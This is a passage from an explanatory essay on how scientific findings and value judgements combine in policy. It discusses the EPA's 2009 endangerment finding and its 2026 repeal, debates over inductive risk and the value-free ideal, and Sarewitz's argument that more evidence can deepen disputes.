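Step 2 is mostly an empirical premise, and step 1 supplies the "must". Congress made several value choices in writing step 1. It decided that a danger to "welfare", which the act defines with a mention of climate, is enough even without a danger to health. It required the agency to act on a reasonable expectation of harm and not wait for proof. It left costs for the later stage, when officials decide how strict the standards should be. The argument doesn't violate Hume's law, because step 1 is a rule and not a finding. Like the duelling code, step 1 can be a bad rule even if it is binding under the rules.

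In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to do so, and that regulating would be unwise even if it could, partly because the science was still developing. The Supreme Court rejected both reasons by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases fit the act's broad definition of an air pollutant, and that the agency couldn't decline to act for policy reasons that Congress hadn't mentioned. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), an analysis from Harvard Law School, stresses that the EPA could then avoid regulating only if it found that greenhouse gases don't contribute to climate change, or if it had a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they do.

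In December 2009 the agency issued its *endangerment finding*, the determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Officials found that six gases, taken together, were warming the climate and would bring more illness and death, higher seas and damage to farming. They found separately that American vehicles contributed to this warming, producing 4.3% of the world's annual emissions. The first standards for cars followed in 2010. Officials later relied on the same finding to regulate other sources, including aircraft, as Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* recounts.

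People usually call the 2009 finding scientific, and most of it is, but officials also had to decide whether 4.3% was enough to count as contributing. They admitted that they would normally expect a larger share for a local pollutant, but argued that because the problem is global, all contributors "must do their part". Otherwise each could excuse itself by pointing at the others. The finding therefore included a sensible principle of fairness that no measurement could have established.

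### Withdrawing the finding

Adler's warning about automatic triggers came true in August 2025, when the EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding behind its own rules. It argued partly that the act doesn't cover greenhouse gases and partly that climate science is too uncertain to show a danger.

For the science, the agency relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Energy Department had recruited early in 2025 to challenge the conventional account of climate change. They argued that warming would probably do less economic harm than most people believe, and that American cuts in emissions would have effects too small to detect. Other climate scientists accused them of misrepresenting research and picking convenient data. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, reviewed the work done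 since 2009 and called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* (McNamara, 2026) is a hostile account of the episode. McNamara works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which is suing the EPA, but she is right that the report was poorly received.

Two environmental organizations also sued over how the Energy Department had run the group. American law requires such advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and keep a fair balance of views. According to a Harvard Law School timeline, a federal court in Massachusetts refused in September 2025 to treat the group as exempt, and on 30 January 2026 declared that the department had broken the law on all three points. The court didn't decide whether the five scientists were right about the climate, and even a fairly chosen committee that met in public could have been wrong.

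The EPA announced its final rule on 12 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 April. The agency had dropped the scientific argument. It wrote that it wasn't relying on the Climate Working Group "for any aspect of this final action" and made no new finding about the danger, although it added that the Administrator, Lee Zeldin, "continues to harbor concerns" about the old finding. Its main arguments were now legal. It interpreted "air pollution" in section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which would exclude gases that build up globally. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance.

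So the agency began by attacking step 2 of the argument, the finding, and ended by attacking step 1, the duty. It reversed American policy on vehicle emissions without officially disputing the climate science, which is a strong example of findings not settling policy. The EPA made a similar argument when it wrote that the response to climate change is "a decision vested in Congress". This is correct as a general principle, but critics answer that Congress has already decided, by ordering the agency to act against any pollutant that meets the test. Kranz and colleagues point out that the words "local or regional exposure" do not appear in section 202, and that in 2007 the Supreme Court thought Congress had chosen broad language so that the act could deal with new problems. The EPA can reply that before 2009 it regulated local and regional pollution, and that in 2009 Congress considered but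 didn't pass a bill to give it explicit power over greenhouse gases. This is a dispute about what a law means, and neither climate scientists nor moral philosophers have special authority to resolve it.

### The claim of futility

The EPA also argued that the standards were futile. Its staff modelled a case in which every car and lorry in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, and found that by 2100 the world would be 0.037°C cooler than otherwise and the sea 1.4 centimetres lower. Real standards would do less because they apply only to new vehicles. If they halved emissions, the effect would be about 0.019°C. For comparison, the EPA noted that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. It concluded that imposing trillions of dollars in costs for so little effect was unreasonable.

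Critics reply that this is a scientific claim presented as a legal one. Kranz and colleagues argue that the rule still depends on the conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. McNamara complains that the EPA used a climate model to justify the rule but refused to answer comments about climate science, saying they were outside its scope. This is a strong complaint about procedure, but the model is probably not the main disagreement, because several commenters ran their own and, according to the agency, got similar results. The two sides disagree about whether 0.037°C is too little to matter, which is largely a value judgement.

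The effect is too small compared with natural variation to pick out on a graph of yearly temperatures, but it could still be harmful. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and a rule could save 10 of them even though the drop would be too small to notice amid the yearly changes in that total.

A rough calculation shows how much the choices described above matter. Suppose each degree of warming costs 1% of world output, which is lower than most recent estimates, and by 2100 the world produces $330 trillion a year, about three times as much as now. Warming of 0.037°C would then cost about $120 billion in that year alone. That is worth about $44 billion today at Stern's discount rate and about $2.3 billion at Nordhaus's. A proper estimate would add the damage in every other year and compare the total with the cost of the standards. The social cost of carbon is designed for this,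 and without it the EPA had no way to show that the benefits were trivial beside the costs.

By the agency's own figures, ending all emissions from American vehicles would avoid about 3% of the warming it expects between 2027 and 2100. If 3% is too small to matter, as the agency argues, then anyone could divide the world's emissions into thirty-odd portions that are each too small to matter, and nobody would need to act. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described this mistake in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too slight to notice. Together they cause agony, and it would be strange to say that none of them does anything wrong. The one-minute delays in Wales raised a milder version of the same problem.

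The EPA's best answer is that all the torturers could stop, whereas the United States can't make China or India stop emitting. It wrote that its limits on soot and smog help Americans whatever other countries do, and that limits on greenhouse gases don't help in the same way. This difference matters because if other countries would never follow, Americans would pay a great deal for a very small benefit, most of which would go to foreigners. Whether others would follow is a difficult empirical question. The officials of 2009 and 2026 disagreed about fairness, specifically whether a rich country ought to do its share when others won't.

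The Supreme Court has already considered something like the futility argument. In 2007 the EPA said that the states suing it had no case because regulating American cars would barely affect the climate. The majority answered that agencies usually "whittle away" at large problems, and that American vehicles made "a meaningful contribution" by any standard. The EPA now says that its new argument is different, because emissions that make no material difference to a danger don't "contribute" to it in the sense of section 202(a). If judges accept that, they will have to decide how small a contribution can be and still count. The agency suggested a threshold of about 1%, but it could reach that figure only by counting the reductions the standards would achieve, not everything that vehicles emit.

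### The case in court

Opponents challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as it was published. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) lists the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club among the 17 groups that sued on 18 February. Eighteen young people filed their own challenge the same day, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties followed in March. In April the states and the health and environmental groups also asked the EPA to reconsider. They objected that its staff had done the futility modelling after the public comment period closed, so nobody outside the agency had a chance to check it.

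The case has moved slowly. On 22 April the court declined to schedule the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, 2026). Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of trying to delay the case until a new president takes office in 2029. He cites their request on 29 July to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo its futility analysis (Menton, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026, which quotes the motion). Delay may well suit them, but their complaint is fair, since the agency proposed the rule with one body of evidence and defended it with another. By mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main arguments, and no court has yet decided whether the repeal is lawful.

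Meanwhile, the EPA repealed most of its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants in September. The dispute over vehicles will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the EPA has reason to be hopeful. According to *From Massachusetts to Major Questions*, an article from Georgetown's law school, three of the four dissenters in 2007 are still on the Court, but none of the five justices in the majority are.

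The agency's reading of the act has also complicated the government's position in another case. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing oil companies for the cost of climate damage, and the Justice Department has taken the companies' side in the Supreme Court. It argues that regulating these emissions is the EPA's job, not that of state courts. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, points out that this fits badly with the EPA's position that the Clean Air Act doesn't give it that job. The government can still argue that the Constitution leaves a global problem to federal officials whether they act or not, but Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told her that this argument is weaker.

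The EPA changed its reasoning between the proposal and the final rule, and that affects what can happen after 2029. If the EPA had rescinded the finding because it judged the science too uncertain, a later Administrator could have reviewed the evidence and made the finding again. If the courts agree that the act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, a later Administrator won't be able to do that, however strong the evidence is, and Congress would have to pass a new law.

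## Whether the findings themselves are free of values

Step 2 of the argument treats scientific findings as the neutral part of a case for a policy. Researchers estimate that the lower speed limit would prevent 10 deaths a year, and Ruth and Owen supply the values. Many philosophers of science now think that values also shape the estimate. If they are right, Owen could accept Hume's law and still object that somebody else's values were hidden in the estimate.

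These philosophers reject the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether the evidence supports a claim. The German sociologist Max Weber gave this ideal a classic defence in 1917. Carrier (2021) writes in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* that Weber thought scientists had no special competence in moral, political or economic value judgements.

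The ideal excludes values such as concern for public health or jobs, but allows scientists' preferences for theories that are precise, explain a lot and make successful predictions. Philosophers call these preferences *epistemic* values because they concern what makes knowledge good. Dressel's *Inductive risk* words the ideal as advice to avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements "as much as possible".

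Some scientific advisers try to keep value judgments out of their work. In 2001 Germany's Radiation Protection Commission looked for evidence that long-term mobile phone use was harmful. It refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because it regarded the right level of protection as a political question. Carrier thinks this made the commission's work politically useless. That seems harsh, since it helps a minister to know that nobody has found any harm.

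### Choosing the question

Almost everyone accepts that values guide the choice of topic. A government that pays for research on childhood cancer and not on baldness has made a value judgement, but that is no reason to doubt the findings about cancer. Values also limit methods, since researchers may not experiment on people without their consent, however much they might learn.

The choice of topic can still favor one side of a debate. If researchers count the deaths that a speed limit prevents and nobody counts the hours it adds to journeys, Owen will have less to cite than Ruth. But the count of deaths may be accurate, and Owen can ask for a second study that counts the hours.

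It is worse when values distort the answer. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist and campaigner against genetically modified crops, reported that rats fed modified maize got more cancer. Critics pointed out that the standard method needs groups five times as large, and that his strain of rat was prone to cancer anyway. The journal later retracted the paper. Carrier suspects that Séralini's politics influenced the design. Defenders of the value-free ideal and most of its critics want to prevent studies like this one.

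### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner held that arguments about the choice of topic were too weak to threaten the ideal of value-free science, because its defenders can say that the choice comes before the science starts. His own argument is about the moment when a scientist decides that a claim is true.

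1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question.
6. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

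Rudner compared two factory tests. People should be very sure before accepting the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but they can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. Philosophers later adopted Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

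Premise 4 can be stated exactly. Suppose that inspectors find a chemical in the tap water where Ruth and Owen live, and researchers put the probability *p* that it is harmful at 0.4. The region can filter it out or leave it. Let C1 be the cost of a false alarm (filtering out something harmless) and C2 the cost of a missed hazard.

- Expected cost of filtering: (1 − *p*) × C1
- Expected cost of leaving it: *p* × C2

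Filtering has the lower expected cost when *p* × C2 > (1 − *p*) × C1, or equivalently when *p* > C1/(C1 + C2). Ruth thinks a missed hazard would be nine times as bad as a false alarm. Owen, who expects the filters to double everyone's water bill, thinks the reverse.

| | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Expected cost of filtering | Expected cost of leaving it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Filter |
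| Owen | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 | Leave it |

So Ruth and Owen should act in opposite ways given the same probability. A scientist who announces only that the chemical "is harmful" or "is not harmful" has used her own threshold, which may be very different from Ruth's or Owen's.

### Reporting the probability

The obvious reply is that she should report only the 0.4. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this case in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Other people could then judge for themselves how bad each kind of error would be.

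Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. Batches that did had paralysed American children in 1955. A doctor might want to use the batch on a child, and a vet on a pet monkey. The evidence that it is safe could be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch once and for all must fail either the doctor or the vet. If she reports the probability that it is free of live virus, both can decide sensibly.

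Jeffrey argued that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them. Rudner had answered this three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.4, and must have decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept this second hypothesis either. But he listed Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that books on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving them a probability.

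Rudner's answer is sound but incomplete, and errors in a probability often do little harm. If the figure should have been 0.3 instead of 0.4, Ruth should still filter the water and Owen should still leave it unfiltered. Only people with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4 would choose wrongly.

Advisers also have to report their findings in a form that other people can use. The philosopher Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, and repairs it partly by generalising his assumption about how scientists report results. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "about as likely as not" for 33% to 66%. An author whose estimate is close to 66% has to choose one of these phrases, and could reasonably ask which mistake would do more damage.

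### The same slides, read three times

A more serious problem with Jeffrey's reply is that scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report. The philosopher Heather Douglas described some of these choices in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product.

In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily, especially on its slides of female rats' livers. Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the EPA in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three readings gave different numbers of tumours. By 1990 pathologists had a new classification meant to make such slides easier to judge, but the seven still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote, calling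 agreement among four of them a consensus. Their reading lowered the estimated risk, and the state of Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

If a pathologist counts every borderline slide as cancer, dioxin will probably look more dangerous than it is, and the rules may be too strict. Counting them all as healthy will probably make it look safer than it is, and people may get cancer as a result. Douglas argues that, because pathologists can foresee these consequences, they should consider which mistake would be worse.

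One way to avoid this is to hide from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin. Douglas supports doing so where it works, but it couldn't work completely here because at the two higher doses dioxin had damaged the livers in other ways that any pathologist would recognise. Most of the borderline slides came from those rats.

Scientists then had to interpret the counts. The rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which might mean that small doses are safe. But there were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. There was also some evidence for a safe dose at the middle dose, where eight of the nine cancerous livers showed signs of poisoning. If the poisoning caused the cancers, a dose too small to poison the liver may not cause cancer. Countries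 that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times as high as those in countries that did not, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Any calculated probability that dioxin is harmful already depends on choices like these, and a minister who receives the figure cannot undo them. Researchers can make some of the choices visible, for example by publishing one total that counts the borderline slides as cancer and another that counts them as healthy. But a study with ten such choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible versions, which is more than anyone will read.

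Douglas doesn't think values count as evidence. Wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe it is. In *The Rightful Place of Science* (Douglas, 2021), she says that values help scientists decide whether the evidence is strong enough but don't make it stronger. She also accepts that values matter little when the chance of error is tiny, or when an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in research on beams of atoms.

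This distinction matters in principle, but an outsider may not be able to see it. One pathologist might call borderline slides cancerous because she considers missed cancers worse than false alarms, and another because she wants dioxin banned, yet both could report the same results.

### Concepts that contain values

Even if scientists never made mistakes, some of their concepts would still contain value judgements, as Putnam thought "cruel" does. Carrier's example is research on the menopause. Between 1970 and 2000, most researchers treated a lack of oestrogen as an illness. They linked femininity with fertility and judged treatments by how well they preserved it, which favoured hormone replacement therapy. A rival approach treated the menopause as a normal stage of life, like puberty. Its supporters could accept every measurement in a successful hormone trial and still deny that the doctors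 had cured anything.

One remedy is to use plainer words. Robert Lackey, an American ecologist, argues that instead of calling an ecosystem "degraded", advisers should say that it has changed or that the number of fish has fallen. This works well for fish but is harder in medicine, because doctors testing a treatment must decide what counts as getting better, and people can disagree about that.

However, the values in a concept don't determine everything researchers find. In 2002 American researchers stopped part of a large trial early because women taking a combination of hormones had more breast cancer and heart disease than women taking a placebo. Doctors could accept this result whether or not they considered menopause an illness.

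### Hedged claims

Gregor Betz defends the ideal against Rudner and Douglas in *In defence of the value free ideal*. He argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully, and he gives the IPCC as a model. Scientists don't have to state a probability. One who isn't sure whether a chemical is harmful can say that the evidence doesn't rule out harm, and that statement may be so well established that no sensible person would worry about it being wrong. In the dioxin case, the pathologists could have reported a range of tumour counts.

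This is probably the best advice anyone has given to scientists who want to keep their values out of their findings. Its weakness is that scientists must also decide how much to hedge. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, 2019) argue that scientific inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. A wider range is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. A forecast that the world will warm by between 0 and 20°C this century is very likely to be right, but nobody could plan a sea wall with it. Douglas adds that saying little, or waiting for better evidence, can also do harm.

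### Du Bois and the public

The American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois had a different reason for keeping values out of science, which Bright (2017) reconstructs in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. Du Bois hoped that research on the lives of Black Americans would lead to social reform, but he thought it would do so only if researchers aimed solely at the truth.

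In 1898 W. E. B. Du Bois wrote that people had come to distrust social research, connecting it with "groundless assumption and humbug," because researchers so often had some scheme to promote. Later, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), he accused historians of distorting the period after the Civil War to make peace in the present. He also criticized Black historians whose sympathies he shared, saying that a wish to prove their case had affected their work.

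Bright points out that Du Bois never properly showed that the public distrusts scientists who have other motives. Surveys that Carrier cites offer some support for Du Bois's claim, since they find that people respect science in general but that many suspect economic and political interests behind research on subjects such as nutrition and climate change. They seem worried about sponsors and campaigners, though, and it is hard to say what they would think of a pathologist who leans towards caution.

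Du Bois's other argument, as Bright reads him, is better. Du Bois believed that democracies decide well when many people apply their own experience to the same reliable knowledge. He argued that women should vote because "no man can know women's wants as well as women themselves". A scientist who adjusts her findings to her own view of the risks replaces the judgement of all those people with her own.

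Suppose the local council thinks that filtering safe tap water and leaving hazardous water unfiltered would be equally bad, so it will filter if the probability of a hazard is above 0.5. A neutral reading of the evidence puts that probability at 0.4. But the laboratory worries more about missing a hazard and counts its doubtful samples as positive, which raises the figure to 0.55. The council then filters water that, by its own values, it should have left alone, and it has no way of knowing this. If the council is also cautious and sets a lower threshold, the decision is adjusted for caution twice.

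Du Bois later had regrets, and compared himself to an engineer who had to build a bridge without waiting for tests of the materials, because the problems he studied "shrieked" for action. Bright takes this as a concession that a scientist may sometimes endorse a hypothesis on less evidence than usual because of the consequences of not endorsing it. But Jeffrey would say that people can act on a hypothesis without calling it established. A council can filter its water because its scientists give a hypothesis a probability of 0.4, and the scientists don't have to raise that estimate to justify the decision.

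### When the data fit several theories

Jeffrey's solution requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has good grounds for one. The economist Charles Manski of Northwestern University addresses such cases in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). He complains that philosophers of inductive risk have assumed that scientists must accept or reject a hypothesis, which is unfair to Jeffrey. Manski thinks researchers should report every possibility that the data and credible assumptions leave open, and that policymakers should consider all of them when choosing.

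Manski's simplest case is missing data. Suppose that doctors give 1,000 patients a new treatment, and that 600 survive, 100 die and 300 lose touch with the doctors. The survival rate could be anywhere from 60%, if all the missing patients died, to 90%, if they all lived. Researchers often assume that the missing patients resemble the others, which would give a rate of 86%. But patients may have lost touch because they were very ill, and a larger trial that lost the same share of patients would leave the range just as wide. Manski would report the full range unless the researchers had good grounds for a narrower one.

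Suppose also that 70% of patients are known to survive with the old treatment. A health service could choose between the two in several reasonable ways.

- *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. The old treatment saves 70% for certain and the new one might save only 60%, so the service keeps the old one.
- *Minimax regret* picks the option that could turn out least far short of the best choice. Keeping the old treatment could cost 20 percentage points of survival and adopting the new one could cost 10, so the service adopts the new one.
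- If the service can treat patients differently, minimax regret favours giving the new treatment to two-thirds of them. The loss can then be no more than about 7 points.

C1 and C2 in the tap water example are regrets in the same sense, because each measures how much worse a mistake is than the right choice. Manski suggests that measuring regret does what Douglas asked for, since it accounts for both the chance of an error and the harm it would do.

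Manski thinks this approach clearly separates the role of society, which decides what counts as welfare, from that of researchers, who list the possible states of the world. He and two colleagues have applied it to climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models and nobody can show that one is best, so Manski and his colleagues proposed that governments consider the forecasts of several credible models, without averaging them, and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

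Manski's approach avoids having to choose among theories that fit the data equally well. But somebody still has to choose between maximin and minimax regret, and the trial cannot show how cautious a health service ought to be. Researchers also have to decide which possibilities are credible enough to list. It is hard to believe that all 300 missing patients died, but whether researchers can safely leave that possibility out depends partly on what would happen if they had. Manski admits that "credible" is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

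### A less clean line

If Rudner and Douglas are right, step 2 of the argument needs a qualification, because some of what scientists report depends on value judgements made by them or their colleagues. Since these values come from the scientists and not from their data, the critics have found more places where somebody must decide what matters. This strengthens the conclusion in step 6 and gives no support to the hope that science can settle policy by itself.

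These judgements don't make a large difference to most findings, so the division of labour holds. In the trial of heart drugs, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo, and doctors should draw the same conclusion under almost any view about false alarms. Measurements of carbon dioxide in the air don't depend on how much the people who take them care about the climate. Values matter more in judging whether a very small dose of dioxin causes cancer, because the evidence is thin and the answer affects both an industry and public health. To test a particular finding, one can ask whether a scientist with other values could reasonably have reported something different, and whether the difference would have changed anyone's decision.

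When a finding depends on a value judgement, scientists can often leave that judgement to someone else by reporting a range or publishing the results under each choice. Legislators can also set the threshold of evidence themselves. The US Congress, for example, told the EPA not to wait for proof of harm, which means risking some false alarms to avoid missing real dangers. Carrier proposes that advisers draw up several policy packages, each based on openly stated values.

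None of these methods will catch every borderline slide. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, argues that scientists should therefore minimise the influence of moral and political values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude it. This seems the most reasonable version of the ideal. Owen can't demand an estimate free of judgement, but he can ask which of the researchers' choices, if made differently, would have changed the estimate from 10 deaths to 5 or 20, and why they chose as they did.

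## Whether more evidence reduces disagreement

Governments often pay for more research on a long-running public dispute in the hope that it will bring the two sides together. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Daniel Sarewitz (2004), an American scholar of science policy, argued that it often drives them further apart. He was writing about subjects such as climate change, nuclear waste and genetically modified (GM) crops, on which research and political conflict had increased together. He thought scientists contributed to these disputes by doing their job well, and he didn't mainly blame bad science or dishonest scientists.

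### The vote in Florida

Sarewitz began with the question of who won Florida in the American presidential election of 2000, which looks purely factual. The state decided the election, and its certified count put George W. Bush 537 votes ahead of Al Gore out of almost six million. That count left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show either no vote for president or more than one.

Sarewitz imagined handing the disputed 2000 presidential vote in Florida to a team of neutral experts. Statisticians would estimate how often each kind of voting machine made mistakes, psychologists would ask whether confusing ballots had led people to vote for the wrong candidate, and engineers would investigate why some voters hadn't punched a clean hole in the card. But the experts would still have to decide whether a valid vote is any mark that shows what the voter wanted or only a mark that a machine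 can read. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the standard. Sarewitz expected each party to back the experts whose method suited its candidate. Instead, the Supreme Court ended the recounts, and 36 days after the election the country had a president whom most people accepted.

The example shows why people should agree on a standard before anyone knows whom it will help. It is weaker evidence that courts can end disputes that experts can't. The Supreme Court could settle the 2000 election because the losing side accepted its authority. In 2020 Joe Biden's victory survived recounts and dozens of lawsuits, yet in poll after poll most Republicans didn't think he had won fairly.

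### Too many facts

Sarewitz called the general problem an "excess of objectivity". Scientists produce so many sound facts about a complicated subject that each side can assemble a respectable case from them. In 2004, for example, climate modellers had reasons to expect that warming would make hurricanes worse, while disaster researchers had evidence that losses were rising mainly because more people and buildings were in the storms' path. The modellers' case supports cutting emissions, and the disaster researchers' case supports stricter planning rules on the coast. Modellers even used "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions, while disaster researchers used it to mean protecting people from harm.

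Nobody can add up every relevant fact about something like the climate, so, as Sarewitz concluded, even honest people have to select which facts they use. But the two sets of facts about hurricanes don't conflict. A government could accept both, cut emissions and stop people building on flood plains. An excess of facts produces deadlock only when people treat one set as a reason to ignore the other.

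Sarewitz also thought scientists' training affects which facts they care about. Sound travels faster in warmer water, so oceanographers in California planned to measure global warming by timing sounds sent across the ocean. Biologists and environmentalists feared the noise would harm whales. A National Research Council committee could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists thought it supported their objections. The two groups agreed on how little anyone knew but disagreed about what to do in the meantime, much as Ruth and Owen did about the tap water. The experiment would also have benefited the oceanographers but not the whales.

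Sarewitz's third case was a 2001 Nature paper by Ignacio Chapela, an ecologist at Berkeley, and his student David Quist. It reported that genes from GM maize had spread into traditional varieties in Mexico, where the government had banned the GM crop. The fiercest critics were scientists who genetically engineer plants. One of them, Wayne Parrott, objected to almost every step of the laboratory work and said the paper was "not worth the paper it's written on". Allison Snow, an ecologist who studies how genes move from crops to weeds, agreed that the second half was poor but thought the first half was well supported. Sarewitz thought Parrott cared about controlling particular genes, while Snow cared about unplanned effects on a whole ecosystem. He called a scientist's discipline a kind of unavoidable conflict of interest.

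This goes too far, because Snow and Parrott saw the same flaws, and other researchers could test more maize. One team found none of the genes in plants from the same region in 2005, and another found them in a few samples in 2009. Whether the genes had spread was an ordinary but hard factual question. The two disciplines probably disagreed more about how much it would matter if they had.

### Where uncertainty comes from

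Sarewitz argued that scientific uncertainty often reflects a clash between groups of scientists and grows as more of them get involved, though governments usually treat it as a gap that research will fill. From the 1980s, the US Department of Energy studied how fast water moved through Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it wanted to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade, its scientists put the flow at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet the safety standard. Outside reviewers then pressed the department to dig a tunnel. In the rock 300 metres down, researchers found traces of fallout from nuclear weapons tests, which meant that some water had got there in under 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year.

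Sarewitz saw this as a case in which research and wider scrutiny had increased uncertainty. It could also count as a success, since better evidence had shown that the earlier range was too narrow. Still, the evidence didn't decide the policy. Congress and President Bush approved the site in 2002, when scientists were less sure of its safety than before. The Obama administration later abandoned it, calling it unworkable without saying it was unsafe.

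### Why people would rather argue about evidence

A *scientised dispute* is a conflict over values or interests that people treat as a disagreement about evidence. Sarewitz pointed out that predicting the effects of an immigration policy is probably no harder than predicting the state of a nuclear waste site in 10,000 years. But politicians debate immigration largely in terms of what kind of country they want, and nuclear waste largely in terms of geology.

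Both sides have reasons to prefer arguing about the geology. Supporters of a policy hope that scientific authority will make their preference look necessary. Opponents can ask for more research, which sounds more responsible than saying they don't want to pay. Dotson's *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes* describes a 2015 Senate hearing called "Data or Dogma", at which the Republican Ted Cruz said he wanted policy to follow "the actual science and the actual data". His opponents on climate change said much the same. Dotson also argues that when businesses demand "sound science", they often mean that regulators should wait for conclusive proof of harm, which can take decades.

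Sometimes the law makes people argue about science when they object for other reasons. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country may restrict food imports to protect health only if it has scientific grounds. Sarewitz cited surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they wouldn't buy GM food even if it were safe, better for the environment and cheaper. They worried about the power of multinational companies and the future of European farming, but their governments had to argue about health risks. Mexico later faced a similar requirement. In December 2024 a trade panel ruled that its restrictions on GM maize lacked a proper scientific basis, and Mexico dropped them. In March 2025 it amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize and described maize as part of the national identity, a reason that a feeding trial can't refute.

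The philosopher Daniel Hicks reached a similar view of GM crops after joining the board of a food co-operative in Indiana. In *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), Hicks recounts that some members wanted to ban GM food from the shelves, while others, including biologists who shared most of their environmental views, saw GM crops as a way to use fewer chemicals. Hicks concluded that the real disagreement was about whether farming should be a business that feeds a world market or something people value for its place in a culture and a landscape.

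Hicks is probably right about many campaigners. But a survey cited in the same essay found that 88% of American scientists and only 37% of the public thought GM food was safe to eat. Some of the public who didn't think so must simply be worried about their health, and evidence about safety is what they need.

Sarewitz proposed a "quiet period" in heated disputes. Anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would also have to state their values and interests, and politicians would settle on goals before scientists studied how to reach them. The rule about stating interests seems sensible. Settling the goals first is harder, because people often don't know what they want until they know what they would have to give up for it. Ruth and Owen couldn't have had their argument without an estimate of how many deaths the lower speed limit would prevent.

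### What happens when people learn the facts

Sarewitz wrote about disputes in which each side has its own experts. Other researchers have tested the simpler idea that people would support different policies if they knew the facts.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. They told the first group that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They told the second group the same thing, and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. The third group received a message unrelated to the consensus. Beforehand, participants had estimated, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agreed about human causes.

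The 97% message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw it gave a higher figure than about 68% of those who didn't. It raised belief that people are causing climate change by 0.10 standard deviations and worry by 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the figure about a crisis made almost no difference.

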